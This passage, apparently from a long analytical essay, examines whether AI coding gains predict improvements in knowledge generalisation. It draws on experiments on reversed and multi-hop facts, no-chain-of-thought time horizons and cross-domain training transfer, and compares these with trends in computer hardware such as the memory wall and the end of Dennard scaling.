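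Two changes to the experiment did allow the models to combine facts without a chain of thought: putting both facts in the same training document or in the prompt, and pairing an invented fact with a real one. For example, Llama learned that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name the language's creator. It had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of two-hop questions correctly.

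The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the real ones, so it could have answered at most about two thirds of the questions by combining facts. It answered 20% correctly, which is roughly three in ten of those for which it probably knew both facts. No text could have linked the fictional woman to Odersky, so this is strong evidence that a model can combine separately learned facts internally.

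Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact made such a difference, but their results are a reason not to treat either extreme as typical. Tests with two invented facts probably make models look worse than they are at using what they learned in pretraining, and tests with familiar real facts can make them look better.

### Recent models on two and three facts

In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tested recent models, without a chain of thought, on questions that require combining real facts, and controlled for lucky guesses. A suitable question would be "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Hardly any text would link Tesla to radon in this way, and a random guess among the 118 elements would be right less than 1% of the time.

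Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Recent models can evidently combine facts from pretraining without writing out their reasoning, although they often fail.

Adding a third fact to the chain makes questions disproportionately harder. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two-hop questions. If each link had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be 77%, and the model would score 46% on three-hop questions. It actually scored 34%. The same calculation for Opus 4 predicts 17% on three-hop questions, more than twice its actual score. Gemini 3 Pro also recalled many more obscure facts than Opus 4 on SimpleQA Verified, so part of its lead on these questions may come from knowing more of the facts.

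Greenblatt also found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4 on this test of combining facts without a chain of thought. But Opus 4.5 did better at coding. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the 50% time horizon, the length of software tasks a model can complete about half the time, at 101 minutes for Opus 4 and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5.

The coding gain is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's earlier set of tasks, compared with 5 hours 20 minutes on the new version. Even if METR's later correction took off the full 20%, Opus 4.5's horizon would still be 4 hours 16 minutes, about two and a half times Opus 4's original figure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the choice of tasks affects the estimates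 more than the statistical method does.

The gain also depends on the success rate required. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reports that the model's 80% horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, is only 27 minutes, similar to those of earlier models. Opus 4.5 could sometimes complete much longer tasks than earlier models, but the length of task it could complete reliably had hardly grown.

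If Greenblatt's result is not due to chance, the pair shows that better coding does not always bring better knowledge generalisation. A developer can release a model that is much better at coding but no better at combining stored facts internally.

This pair of models can't show that the two abilities generally diverge. Even when two abilities are fairly highly correlated, many pairs of models rank in opposite orders on them. If two abilities with bell-shaped distributions had a rank correlation of 0.68, the median that Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories, about a quarter of randomly chosen pairs would rank in opposite orders. People are also more likely to notice and discuss such a pair than one in which the same model is better at both.

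Comparing the two models also doesn't reveal what caused the difference. Anthropic may have changed the model's size, training text or post-training between versions. Opus 4.5 may also have become worse at answering without thinking because its training relied more on thinking first. A smaller model might store fewer facts or have fewer layers for combining them, while a model that depends more on thinking might combine facts just as well when it can write out its reasoning.

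### Time horizons without a chain of thought

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, gives a longer series for latent reasoning in general. It describes a project by Redwood Research and other groups that extends Greenblatt's work. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and several other subjects. The models had to answer without any intermediate reasoning.

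The researchers estimated time horizons with METR's method. For some benchmarks they had human completion times or ran small trials, and for the rest they used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. They also measured difficulty by the fewest tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve a question in any of eight attempts. This measure doesn't depend on human times, but it leaves out questions that o3-mini never solved.

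| Measure | GPT-5.5's 50% horizon | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human working time | About 3 minutes | 373 days | 167 to 691 days |
| Reasoning tokens used by o3-mini | About 1,500 tokens | 437 days | 341 to 571 days |

For comparison, Ward and colleagues cite METR's original estimate that horizons on software tasks double every 182 days when models can use a chain of thought. At these rates, a horizon would grow about fourfold in two years without a chain of thought and sixteenfold with one. Ward and colleagues say the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most gains since then have come from reasoning that models write out.

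The confidence interval for human time includes 182 days, so these data alone don't show that the trend without a chain of thought is slower. The interval for tokens is narrower and lies entirely above 182 days, but it omits uncertainty about how well o3-mini's tokens measure difficulty, and a doubling in tokens need not equal a doubling in human time. GPT-5.5 reaches about three minutes, while the best models reach many hours on METR's software tasks. This large gap makes a slower trend plausible, but the tasks also differ, and METR's agents can read files, run programs and correct their mistakes.

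The results for separate subjects are more relevant to whether coding and knowledge follow different trends. Estimated doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days across subjects, all longer than 182 days. If coding improves this slowly when models must answer immediately, much of its apparent lead over knowledge generalisation comes from models being able to think before answering, rather than from anything special about code. However, the estimates are too uncertain to rule out moderate differences between subjects.

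Ward and colleagues' horizons measure how much latent reasoning a model can do across a mixture of questions. The researchers acknowledge that some of the questions test simple recall, and others supply all the information needed to answer them. A model could therefore score higher without getting better at reversing or combining facts it has learned. The true horizons may also be higher than measured, because answering at once is unusual for models trained to reason first, and better prompts might improve their scores.

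### Whether thinking and search solve the problem

Arguably, these weaknesses hardly matter, because people rarely need a model to answer without thinking or looking anything up. There is good evidence that thinking and search help. Balesni and colleagues' models combined even invented facts when they could write out the steps, and the thinking that Chaudhry and colleagues trained models to do carried over to new facts. Search can also remove much of the difficulty with reversals, because models easily reverse facts that are in their prompt. A web page about Tom Cruise's mother, for example, puts the relevant fact there.

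If this reply is right, the trend in knowledge generalisation could depend on whether models can think and search. Generalisation could improve nearly as fast as coding when they can, since developers also train models to reason and use tools for coding, but it could still improve slowly when they can't. Evidence that a whole system has become good at using what it knows would therefore not show that the model can do so from its weights alone.

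The reply is strongest when the question already specifies which facts to connect. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model has to identify the performer and then the spouse. Someone who realises that a method from one field solves a problem in another does so without being told which facts to connect. A model would have to come up with the method before it could write it down or search for it, just as the model looking for the Kraken swimmer had to come up with her name before it could check it.

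Balesni and colleagues' results suggest that this could be a serious limitation. Their models combined new facts more easily when the facts had appeared in the same document, which usually means a person had already seen that they were related. A new idea often requires connecting facts that nobody has put together. A model using a long chain of thought may find some of these connections by trying far more possibilities than a person has time for. None of these experiments tests how often it would succeed, because every question names the relation the model has to use.

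### Too few data for a trend

The scores on reversals can't be combined into a trend line. GPT-3 scored 0.1% on invented people in 2023, and a much smaller Llama model scored about 50% on invented couples in 2026, but the Llama model had special training and was asked different questions. GPT-4's score of 33% on celebrities' parents could serve as a baseline if researchers asked later models the same questions. They would also need to ask about new celebrities, because Tom Cruise's mother has become a standard example and later training text is likely to contain the answer in both directions.

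Greenblatt's questions are better suited to tracking a trend, since the same set can test every new model. But Opus 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 came out within about half a year of one another, and the differences between developers were larger than any steady gain expected in that time. Ward and colleagues' series is long enough to fit a trend, but it doesn't isolate knowledge generalisation, and the upper end of its confidence interval for the doubling time is four times the lower end.

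A usable series would test each new model on the same reversed and multi-hop questions, with and without a chain of thought. It would also test each underlying fact separately and score a multi-hop question only when the model recalled every fact involved. Otherwise, a model that had only learned more facts would appear better at combining them. In Balesni and colleagues' test with real facts, for example, raising recall from 65% to 100% would lift the two-hop score from 20% to about 31%, even if the model were no better at combining facts.

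## Whether training on code improves other abilities

Knowledge generalisation has no usable trend line, but training experiments offer another way to judge whether it should improve with coding. If training on code makes a model better at using what it knows, progress in coding will also improve knowledge generalisation.

### The deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's two explanations of why one number predicts so many benchmark scores imply different effects of extra training on code. In the deep world, extra code can raise coding scores only by raising the one underlying ability, so scores on history questions and reversed facts should rise too. In the contingent world, extra code should improve coding without changing other abilities, or even weaken them, because a larger share of code in training leaves less room for everything else.

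Epoch AI points out that the history of AI offers examples of both worlds. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, while early language models improved at many tasks at once. Developers also invest heavily in specialised practice tasks for particular industries, which would make little sense if practice at code improved everything. Epoch AI considers this spending stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claude's lean towards coding, but adds that training on such tasks might still transfer widely.

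Training on code may improve other abilities, but less than it improves coding, so the size of any transfer matters as much as whether it occurs.

### Adding code to pretraining

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained 64 small models from scratch. In one experiment, they trained six models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with the share of code ranging from 0% to 100%. Coding scores rose steadily with the share of code. Scores on reasoning tests in ordinary language peaked at 25% code, 3.4% above the model trained without code, and dropped sharply only above 75%. Scores on two sets of factual questions fell as the share of code rose, and compared with the model trained without code, they were 3.4% lower at 25% code, 31% lower at 75% and 86% lower at 100%.

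Much of the fall in factual scores comes from the design of the experiment, though it looks like a sign that facts about the world can't be worked out by reasoning. Every model read the same total number of tokens, so adding code meant removing text. The model trained on 75% code read only 50 billion tokens of text, a quarter of what the text-only model read. It probably knew fewer facts because it had seen fewer, and code need not have interfered with its learning.

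A different order of training gave a better result for knowledge. Aryabumi and colleagues trained a model first on equal parts of code and text, then on text with about 10% code. It scored 8.2% higher than a text-only model on reasoning and 4.1% higher on knowledge, despite being trained on less ordinary text. These percentages are relative, so a 4.1% gain would raise a score of 20% to only 20.8%. A model that started with pure code gained 8.8% on reasoning but scored about 14% below the text-only model on knowledge.

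Code also helped in the last stage of pretraining, when developers switch to higher-quality material. With 20% code in this material, knowledge scores rose by 10.1%, compared with 3.1% without it. Code contains few of the facts needed to answer trivia questions, so the models probably got better at retrieving facts or answering questions rather than storing more facts.

The same experiments show how two abilities can rise together because of a common cause, in this case model size, without either helping the other. Aryabumi and colleagues kept the training recipe the same and enlarged this model from 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which raised its knowledge score 2.7-fold and its coding score 2.5-fold.

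Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, designed their experiments to separate the effect of adding code from that of removing text. Code replaced text in some runs and was added to a fixed amount of text in others. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How code helps different tasks?*, summarise the results as gains in mathematics and structured tasks, with losses on other language tasks and tasks that depend on knowledge. So code in pretraining seems to help reasoning fairly reliably, while its effect on factual recall depends on how much text it displaces and when in training it is introduced.

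### Practice at mathematics

Most recent gains in coding came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, applied after pretraining. The best-known test of whether such training transfers to other abilities used mathematics. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems alone. They trained one copy to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions and another by reinforcement learning on its own solutions.

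| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (healthcare questions) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

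Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the programming score by 10.9 points without any programming practice, which is clear evidence against a purely contingent world. Training by imitation raised the mathematics score almost as much but made the model worse at programming. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference to whether a model learns from its own attempts. This changes the model less than copying someone else's answers does, so the model forgets less.

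Knowledge seems to have improved less than reasoning. The score on HeadQA, probably the test in the table that depends most on recalling facts, rose by only 2.6 points. The score on GPQA Diamond, which mixes recall with reasoning, rose by 15.1 points. Neither test measures knowledge generalisation separately from other abilities.

Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiplying by 100. They report 79.6 for the four other reasoning tests, which suggests that most of the improvement carried over, but this figure depends almost entirely on ACPBench, where the score rose sixfold. Without ACPBench, the figure recalculated from the published scores is about 15. The rise on ACPBench may also partly reflect better-formed answers, because a model fresh from pretraining can score very badly when it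 doesn't answer in the form a test expects.

The order of training also matters. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that a model trained on science and then mathematics scored 12.9 points lower on science than one trained only on science. A model trained in the reverse order scored 2.5 points higher on science than the science-only model. Logic and puzzles gained little from training on other subjects. The paper suggests that pretraining had included little of this material, so reinforcement learning on other subjects had little existing ability to strengthen.

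MBZUAI's *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* describes broader experiments, with 3,000 questions from each of six fields and models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The effects on other fields were again uneven. Transfer that depends on which two subjects are involved, and on their order, does not fit the idea of a single underlying ability.

### Practice at code

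Experiments that train on code and test other abilities matter more for forecasts based on coding, but their results are weaker. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 12,000 programming problems. The base version had only been pretrained, while the instruct version had also learned from example answers. Both improved at programming. Their scores on mathematics and puzzles, which were not part of this training, changed as follows:

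| Test | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 56.4% | 50.8% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 10.0% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 1.1% | 0.0% | 24.4% | 22.6% |
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 17.9% | 13.9% | 10.1% | 17.6% |
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 0.3% | 31.2% | 31.5% | 32.1% |

The base version got worse on four of the five tests. Li and colleagues found that it had picked up the rigid format of the programming problems, which often prevented the scoring program from finding its answers to other questions. Its score on zebra puzzles rose from almost nothing to about the level of the instruct version, which may also be an effect of answer format. The instruct version could already present answers properly, so its results are a better guide to transfer. It improved on four tests,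 but its gain on AIME, which has only 30 questions, was a single extra right answer.

Li and colleagues also tested the reverse and found that mathematics training hurt coding. Training on Countdown cut the base version's average coding score from 67.5% to 29.6%. Huan and colleagues found that mathematics training improved coding, but they used a larger model, different problems and a different programming test. Results from one model and one set of problems evidently don't predict results from others well.

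Two studies from 2026 suggest that mathematics helps code more than code helps mathematics. *ROSS* (2026) tests a method in which a model learns again from selected parts of its own attempts. After training on mathematics, the model improved on every coding and instruction-following test in the study. After training on code, its scores on three mathematics contests changed by −1.8, +1.6 and +2.7 points. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trains models to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics answers also improved the choice of code, but training on code did little to improve the choice of mathematics answers.

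This asymmetry makes it harder to infer general progress from coding scores. If training on mathematics raises coding scores but training on code hardly raises mathematics scores, the two scores will be correlated across models, yet a developer who concentrates on code will gain little elsewhere.

Yu and colleagues found the most consistent benefit from code. They trained six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters to imitate example solutions to 1,706 short Python problems of mixed types, rather than using reinforcement learning. All six models' average scores on five question-answering tests, covering science, law, finance and medicine, rose by between 0.6 and 2.9 points. Coding scores rose in only three of the six, and one model's coding score fell by 6.5 points.

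Better reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation if training on code improves answers about science more reliably than it improves coding. Python solutions teach almost no science, so the models must have used existing knowledge better or changed how they answered. Much of the gain came from two multiple-choice science tests, which were scored by comparing the probabilities the model gave to each option. Yu and colleagues also trained each of the six models separately on ten types of problem. The average question-answering score rose for all 60 combinations of model and problem type, but when they checked one run of each without the two science tests, only 45 still showed a gain. They ran no significance tests and say the mechanism remains unresolved.

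A far larger model gives a better idea of what training on code teaches. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 software tasks. The model improved on all six coding benchmarks they tried, including some with much longer tasks than any in its training. On SWE-Marathon, where the tasks are to build complete software systems, it solved five of 20 tasks, up from one.

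When the untrained model failed, it had usually come close to succeeding. In a typical failed attempt on one benchmark, its code passed 86% of the required tests. Mehta and colleagues compared its attempts with those of the trained model on tasks that only the trained model solved. The trained model was better at covering every requirement, testing its work against the request and keeping existing features intact. They conclude that the trained model had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than knowledge of particular fields.

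That conclusion comes from tasks on which the training had succeeded. The researchers also work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, and each score apart from two published baselines comes from a single run. The explanation is still plausible, and the same group's earlier work supports it. After a model was trained on long office tasks that involved no software engineering, its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

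*Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* found that reinforcement fine-tuning improved agents reliably on harder tasks in a familiar setting, but unreliably in settings with different background knowledge or controls.

If code mainly teaches persistence and checking, it should help knowledge generalisation more when a model can reason before answering. The model could then use these habits to answer a reversed question by listing candidates and testing each one. This would fit the much slower progress of models without a chain of thought, but none of these experiments included reversed facts or questions that combine two facts.

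### The abilities that coding tests draw on

Progress on coding tests would be stronger evidence about other abilities if those tests required many abilities at once. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to measure which abilities a test requires by damaging a model. They defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, recall of long-term knowledge and understanding of how things relate, and had o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They then estimated which of the model's weights mattered most for each set of questions, zeroed about 1% of the weights in one type of layer, and tested the damaged model on ordinary benchmarks.

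Their impact score is the share of the model's performance above chance that disappears:

impact = (score before − score after) / (score before − chance score)

For example, Llama 3.1 8B answered 17.9% of factual questions correctly on the Natural Questions benchmark. Its score fell to 12.0% when the weights for recalling details from a passage were set to zero. Chance is zero because the model has to write the answer, so the impact is the 5.9-point drop divided by 17.9, or 0.33. Setting the same weights to zero lowered its score on school arithmetic from 77.3% to 73.5%, an impact of only 0.05.

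Damaging a model's abilities lowered its scores most on two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, and damage to almost any ability lowered its MBPP score. Kim and colleagues conclude that programming requires an unusually broad range of skills. This would explain why a coding score is a good guide to a model's general level.

One misplaced character can make a program fail, while a model that makes a small error may still choose the right option in a multiple-choice test. Some of the apparent breadth may therefore come from how easily programs break. Kim and colleagues also profiled only three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the profiles agreed only moderately.

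Even if programming needs many abilities, practising it may not improve them all. A model may need to remember how a software library works to write a program, but writing the program will not teach it facts about other subjects. Kim and colleagues argue that narrow training brings only modest gains on coding tests because the tests are broad. Mehta and colleagues' results suggest otherwise for long software tasks, where narrow training brought large gains on some benchmarks.

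### Why coding has improved so quickly

Karpathy explains uneven progress by how easily a program can check an answer. According to The Decoder, he argues that models can learn any task whose results someone can verify, whereas older software could automate any task that programmers could specify. If a program can score attempts automatically, developers can train a model on a million of them.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the training procedure compares several attempts at the same task, say eight. If all eight fail, or all succeed, there is no difference to learn from. When each attempt has an independent probability q of success, the chance of this is

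q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

Mehta and colleagues calculate that at a success rate of 10%, the model learns nothing from 43% of tasks, and at 5%, it learns nothing from 66%. Software tasks can reduce this waste because each can have many separate checks. In their training, an attempt that passed three of twelve checks scored 0.25, so one failed attempt could score higher than another. An attempt that broke an existing feature scored zero. For work without such checks, developers need human judgements, which are slow and expensive.

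Checks on code can also be wrong. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* notes that a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and a correct one can fail because of formatting. The paper suggests this is one reason its training worked better for mathematics than for code.

By Karpathy's criterion, reversed facts should be easy to train on, because a program can check a name instantly. Chaudhry and colleagues used rewards of this kind to train a model to reason about stored facts. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers if the model sometimes produces them. GPT-3's success rate on reversed descriptions was about 0.1%. At that rate, a model given eight attempts at each question would fail all eight on 99.2% of questions. A model that can think before answering succeeds more often, so it has more to learn from. Checkable answers alone therefore can't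 explain why coding leads.

Commercial demand explains much of the rest of the gap between coding and knowledge generalisation. Interconnects' *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress*, from September 2025, argues that chat quality had levelled off and that few people benefit directly from better theoretical mathematics, while better coding was already useful to many. OpenAI had just released a version of GPT-5 specialised for code, and Anthropic had committed its Claude models to programming. Hardly anyone will pay for a model that can name celebrities' children, so developers have reason to put additional training money into code. This widens the gap even if the same spending would improve either ability equally.

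Some of this progress happens outside the model. Interconnects reports large differences between coding products that ran the same Claude model, because some gave it better tools and instructions. These changes don't improve how well the model uses the facts in its weights.

### Attached skills and integrated skills

Ryan Greenblatt describes two ways a model could be exceptionally good at something narrow, such as writing very fast programs for graphics chips. The skill could work like a separate tool that draws only shallowly on the model's other knowledge. Developers could then move it into a small model that was weak at everything else. Alternatively, the skill could come from general ability, specialist knowledge and strategies that the model can also apply elsewhere. Developers could not then separate it from the rest of the model, because a small model could match it only by becoming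 broadly capable.

Practice at an integrated skill, unlike practice at an attached one, teaches the model lessons it can reuse with little further training, even in very different fields. Greenblatt judged that most of leading models' skills were much closer to attached than integrated, especially those they had practised most. He expected their skills to become more integrated as the models improve, but he expected the models to remain worse than people at connecting what they learn. If he is right, transfer from code should grow over time, and trends that separate now could move closer together.

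Small models provide a rough test of how separable coding is from other abilities. For example, o4-mini was good at coding but had poor recall, which suggests that coding can be partly separated from broad knowledge. This doesn't suggest that coding is separate from reasoning, since o4-mini was also good at mathematics.

Critics of Greenblatt's prediction replied that he had little evidence of a shift towards integrated skills. He had cited a study in which models could describe habits they had picked up in training, but a model that can describe itself as good at writing fast programs may still be unable to use that skill elsewhere. It is also hard to find a task that a leading model has never practised. One candidate was working out where a photograph was taken, which o3 could do. But OpenAI could easily have trained o3 on photographs with recorded locations, and GPT-4o, which lacked o3's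 training in reasoning, was almost as good at the task.

### From small experiments to leading models

Most of the controlled experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and trained them briefly. Yu and colleagues, for example, trained their models for 107 steps, while leading developers train on far more tasks. More training could make a model's habits more general or make the model more specialised. We can't tell which from the experiments so far, although Mehta and colleagues' trillion-parameter model shows that habits can spread across different kinds of software work in a model of realistic size.

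Many of the experiments also used Alibaba's Qwen models, which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. Mehta and colleagues cite the argument that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at finding solutions it could already find occasionally. If so, a gain in coding after training on mathematics may come from coding skill the model already had, and a model with different pretraining might show no transfer.

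Leading developers rarely change only one thing between models. According to Aryabumi and colleagues, the share of code in the pretraining data of Meta's Llama models rose from 4.5% for Llama 2 to 17% for Llama 3, but Meta also used far more text and changed much else. A company with a growing training budget can add code without removing any facts, so it can avoid the losses seen in experiments with a fixed budget. Its next model will probably be better at both coding and recall, whether or not the extra code helped recall.

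## The comparison with computer hardware

A company that spends more on training can improve several abilities at once, but not necessarily at the same rate. The history of computer hardware is the basis for one argument that the rates should at least be similar:

1. Processors, memory and storage improved together for decades.
2. They did so because they shared a manufacturing base and because buyers needed all of them. A fast processor is of little use if it spends its time waiting for data.
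3. The abilities of a language model also share their inputs, which are computing power, training text and investment.
4. So coding and knowledge generalisation should improve together too.

The argument depends on whether "together" means over the same period or at the same rate. Computers did improve in all these respects over the same decades, but some parts improved so much faster than others that engineers had to design computers around the difference.

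### How fast each part improved

Engineers describe a component's speed by its bandwidth, the amount it can handle per second, and its latency, the time a single operation takes. A wider pipe delivers more water per second, but the first drop takes just as long to arrive. *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing* (Patterson, 2004) compares products from around 1980 with their successors about 20 years later. It measures processor bandwidth as the peak number of instructions per second, and its memory comparison covers DRAM, a computer's main working memory.

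| Component | Bandwidth, total gain | Bandwidth, per year | Latency, total gain | Latency, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 2,250-fold | 50% | 21-fold | 17% |
| Local network | 1,000-fold | 39% | 16-fold | 12% |
| Disk | 143-fold | 28% | 8-fold | 11% |
| Memory | 120-fold | 27% | 4-fold | 7% |

The highest rate in the table is 50% a year, for processor bandwidth, and the lowest is 7%, for memory latency. Over ten years, these rates multiply performance by

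1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 and 1.07¹⁰ ≈ 2

so a 29-fold gap opens up. Yet the two series are perfectly correlated in logarithms. The logarithm of processor bandwidth rises by 0.41 every year and that of memory speed by 0.07, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line.

This example exaggerates the processor's lead because it compares the processor's bandwidth with memory's latency. Memory bandwidth improves 11-fold in ten years, which leaves a gap in bandwidth of about fivefold. The gap in latency is only 2.4-fold. Processors improved faster on both measures, but the size of the gap depends on the measure, as it does for language models.

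Even within a single component, different properties can improve at different rates. Between 1980 and 2000, the capacity of a memory chip grew 4,000-fold, while the bandwidth of a memory module grew 120-fold and its latency improved only fourfold. The same industry made these chips for the same buyers, so shared factories and demand don't guarantee equal rates.

Patterson gives several reasons why latency lags bandwidth. As transistors shrink, designers can fit more on a chip and run them in parallel, which mainly helps bandwidth. Latency also depends on how far signals travel across the chip, and chips have grown larger. Lower latency usually raises bandwidth, but higher bandwidth doesn't lower latency and can make it worse, for example when data have to queue. Companies also find bandwidth easier to sell, so they put more engineering effort into it.

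Some of these reasons have rough parallels in language models. Training on mathematics seems to improve coding more than training on code improves mathematics, and customers pay for better coding but not for better recall of reversed facts. These parallels show how abilities with shared inputs could improve at different rates, but we can't infer the rates from them.

Processors, memory and disks also had less manufacturing technology in common than the argument assumes. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) notes that processors and memory both use semiconductor technology but are different, and that the speed of a memory chip depends on its size. Disks of that period were mechanical, so reading a piece of data meant waiting for the right spot to come round, which took half a turn on average. Raising the speed from 3,600 to 15,000 turns a minute cut that wait from 8.3 to 2.0 milliseconds,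 which no improvement in transistors could have done.

### The memory wall

Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, worked out what would happen if processors kept outpacing memory. A computer already had a cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor that holds data the program is likely to need. If the processor finds what it needs there with probability p, then

average access time = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

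where t_c is the access time of the cache and t_m that of main memory. Wulf and McKee assumed that the cache supplied the data 99% of the time and that main memory was four times slower than the cache. They also assumed that processors and caches would get 80% faster each year and main memory 7%. The average access would then take 1.52 processor cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010.

At least one instruction in five accesses memory. Once the average access takes more than five cycles, memory alone determines how long a program runs, so a faster processor no longer helps. Wulf and McKee called this point the memory wall and expected computers to reach it in less than ten years.

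They added that their prediction was probably wrong, because every earlier forecast that computers would stop getting faster had relied on unstated assumptions that later proved false. Some of their own assumptions were weak. *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, a later critique, objects mainly to the assumption that a fixed 1% of accesses miss the cache, since computers can avoid some of these misses. They also assumed a growth rate of 80%, well above the 50% that Patterson measured. At 50%, the formula reaches five cycles after about 14 years instead of nine.

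Wulf and McKee were right, however, that the gap would widen. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that the peak computing speed of server hardware had tripled every two years over two decades, while memory bandwidth had grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of the connections between chips 1.4-fold every two years. Over 20 years, these rates compound to gains of about 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold respectively. Memory bandwidth grew 26% a year, almost the same as Patterson's 27% for the previous two decades. It seems to have grown at a steady rate for about 40 years, regardless of how fast processors improved.

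The gap is smaller in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covers 47 AI chips released between 2010 and 2023. Their computing speed doubled every 2.3 years, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 2.6. Memory capacity and bandwidth both doubled about every four years, with intervals of 3 to 6 and 3 to 5. At these rates, computing speed grows 20-fold in ten years and memory bandwidth about sixfold. The computing speed figure is for calculations with 32-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that switching to 16-bit numbers and specialised circuits increased speed by a further factor of about ten, which may explain part of the difference from Gholami and colleagues' figures.

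These rates describe individual chips. Across all AI chips shipped since 2022, total memory bandwidth has grown 4.1-fold a year and total computing capacity about 3.3-fold, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated the two rates separately, so the difference between them is uncertain, but there is no sign that total bandwidth is growing more slowly than computing capacity.

One reason is that companies have been buying chips with more memory. Nvidia's H200, for example, has 76% more memory than the H100, which it largely replaced. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimated in May 2026 that memory made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. Some of that increase may reflect higher prices, because demand for fast memory has exceeded supply. Still, buyers have evidently responded to the shortage by spending more on memory, the component that was limiting them.

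*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that memory still limits language models more than arithmetic does, and that fetching data from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from on-chip memory.

### The end of Dennard scaling

Two measures of the same component can also improve together for decades and then separate. In 1974, Robert Dennard of IBM described how engineers could make transistors smaller without making chips run hotter. The power a transistor uses is roughly

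power = C × V² × F

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it, per volt), V is the voltage and F is how often it switches. Suppose engineers make every dimension 1.4 times smaller, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area. C falls by a factor of 1.4. If they lower the voltage by the same factor, they can raise the frequency by 1.4 and each transistor will use half as much power. Twice as many transistors at half the power use the same total, so the chip is faster but no hotter.

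While this worked, each generation of chips had more transistors and a higher clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second. In Patterson's milestones, clock speed rose from 12.5 million cycles per second for a 1982 Intel processor to 1.5 billion for a 2001 one.

The clock speed then stalled. Horowitz (2014) explains that processors had reached about 100 watts, the most that cheap, reasonably quiet air cooling could handle in an office. Engineers could also no longer lower the voltage, because too much current leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off. If the voltage stays the same in the example above, each smaller, faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, and the chip produces twice as much heat in the same area.

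Designers stopped raising the clock speed and put several processors, called cores, on each chip instead. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, in *Power challenges may end the multicore era*, date the industry's shift to 2004. The number of transistors kept growing at its traditional rate, but the speed and energy efficiency of each transistor did not keep up. More cores help only if programmers can divide the work between them.

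An analyst in 2000 could have used transistor counts to predict clock speeds, with decades of data to support the method. It would have failed within a few years, because the link between the two trends had depended on engineers' ability to keep lowering the voltage. A correlation between coding and other abilities could break down in the same way if it depends on how developers train models. A similar change may already have happened. Ward and colleagues say that progress with and without a chain of thought diverged after GPT-4, although their estimates are too uncertain to show by how much.

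### How a slow part limits the whole

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

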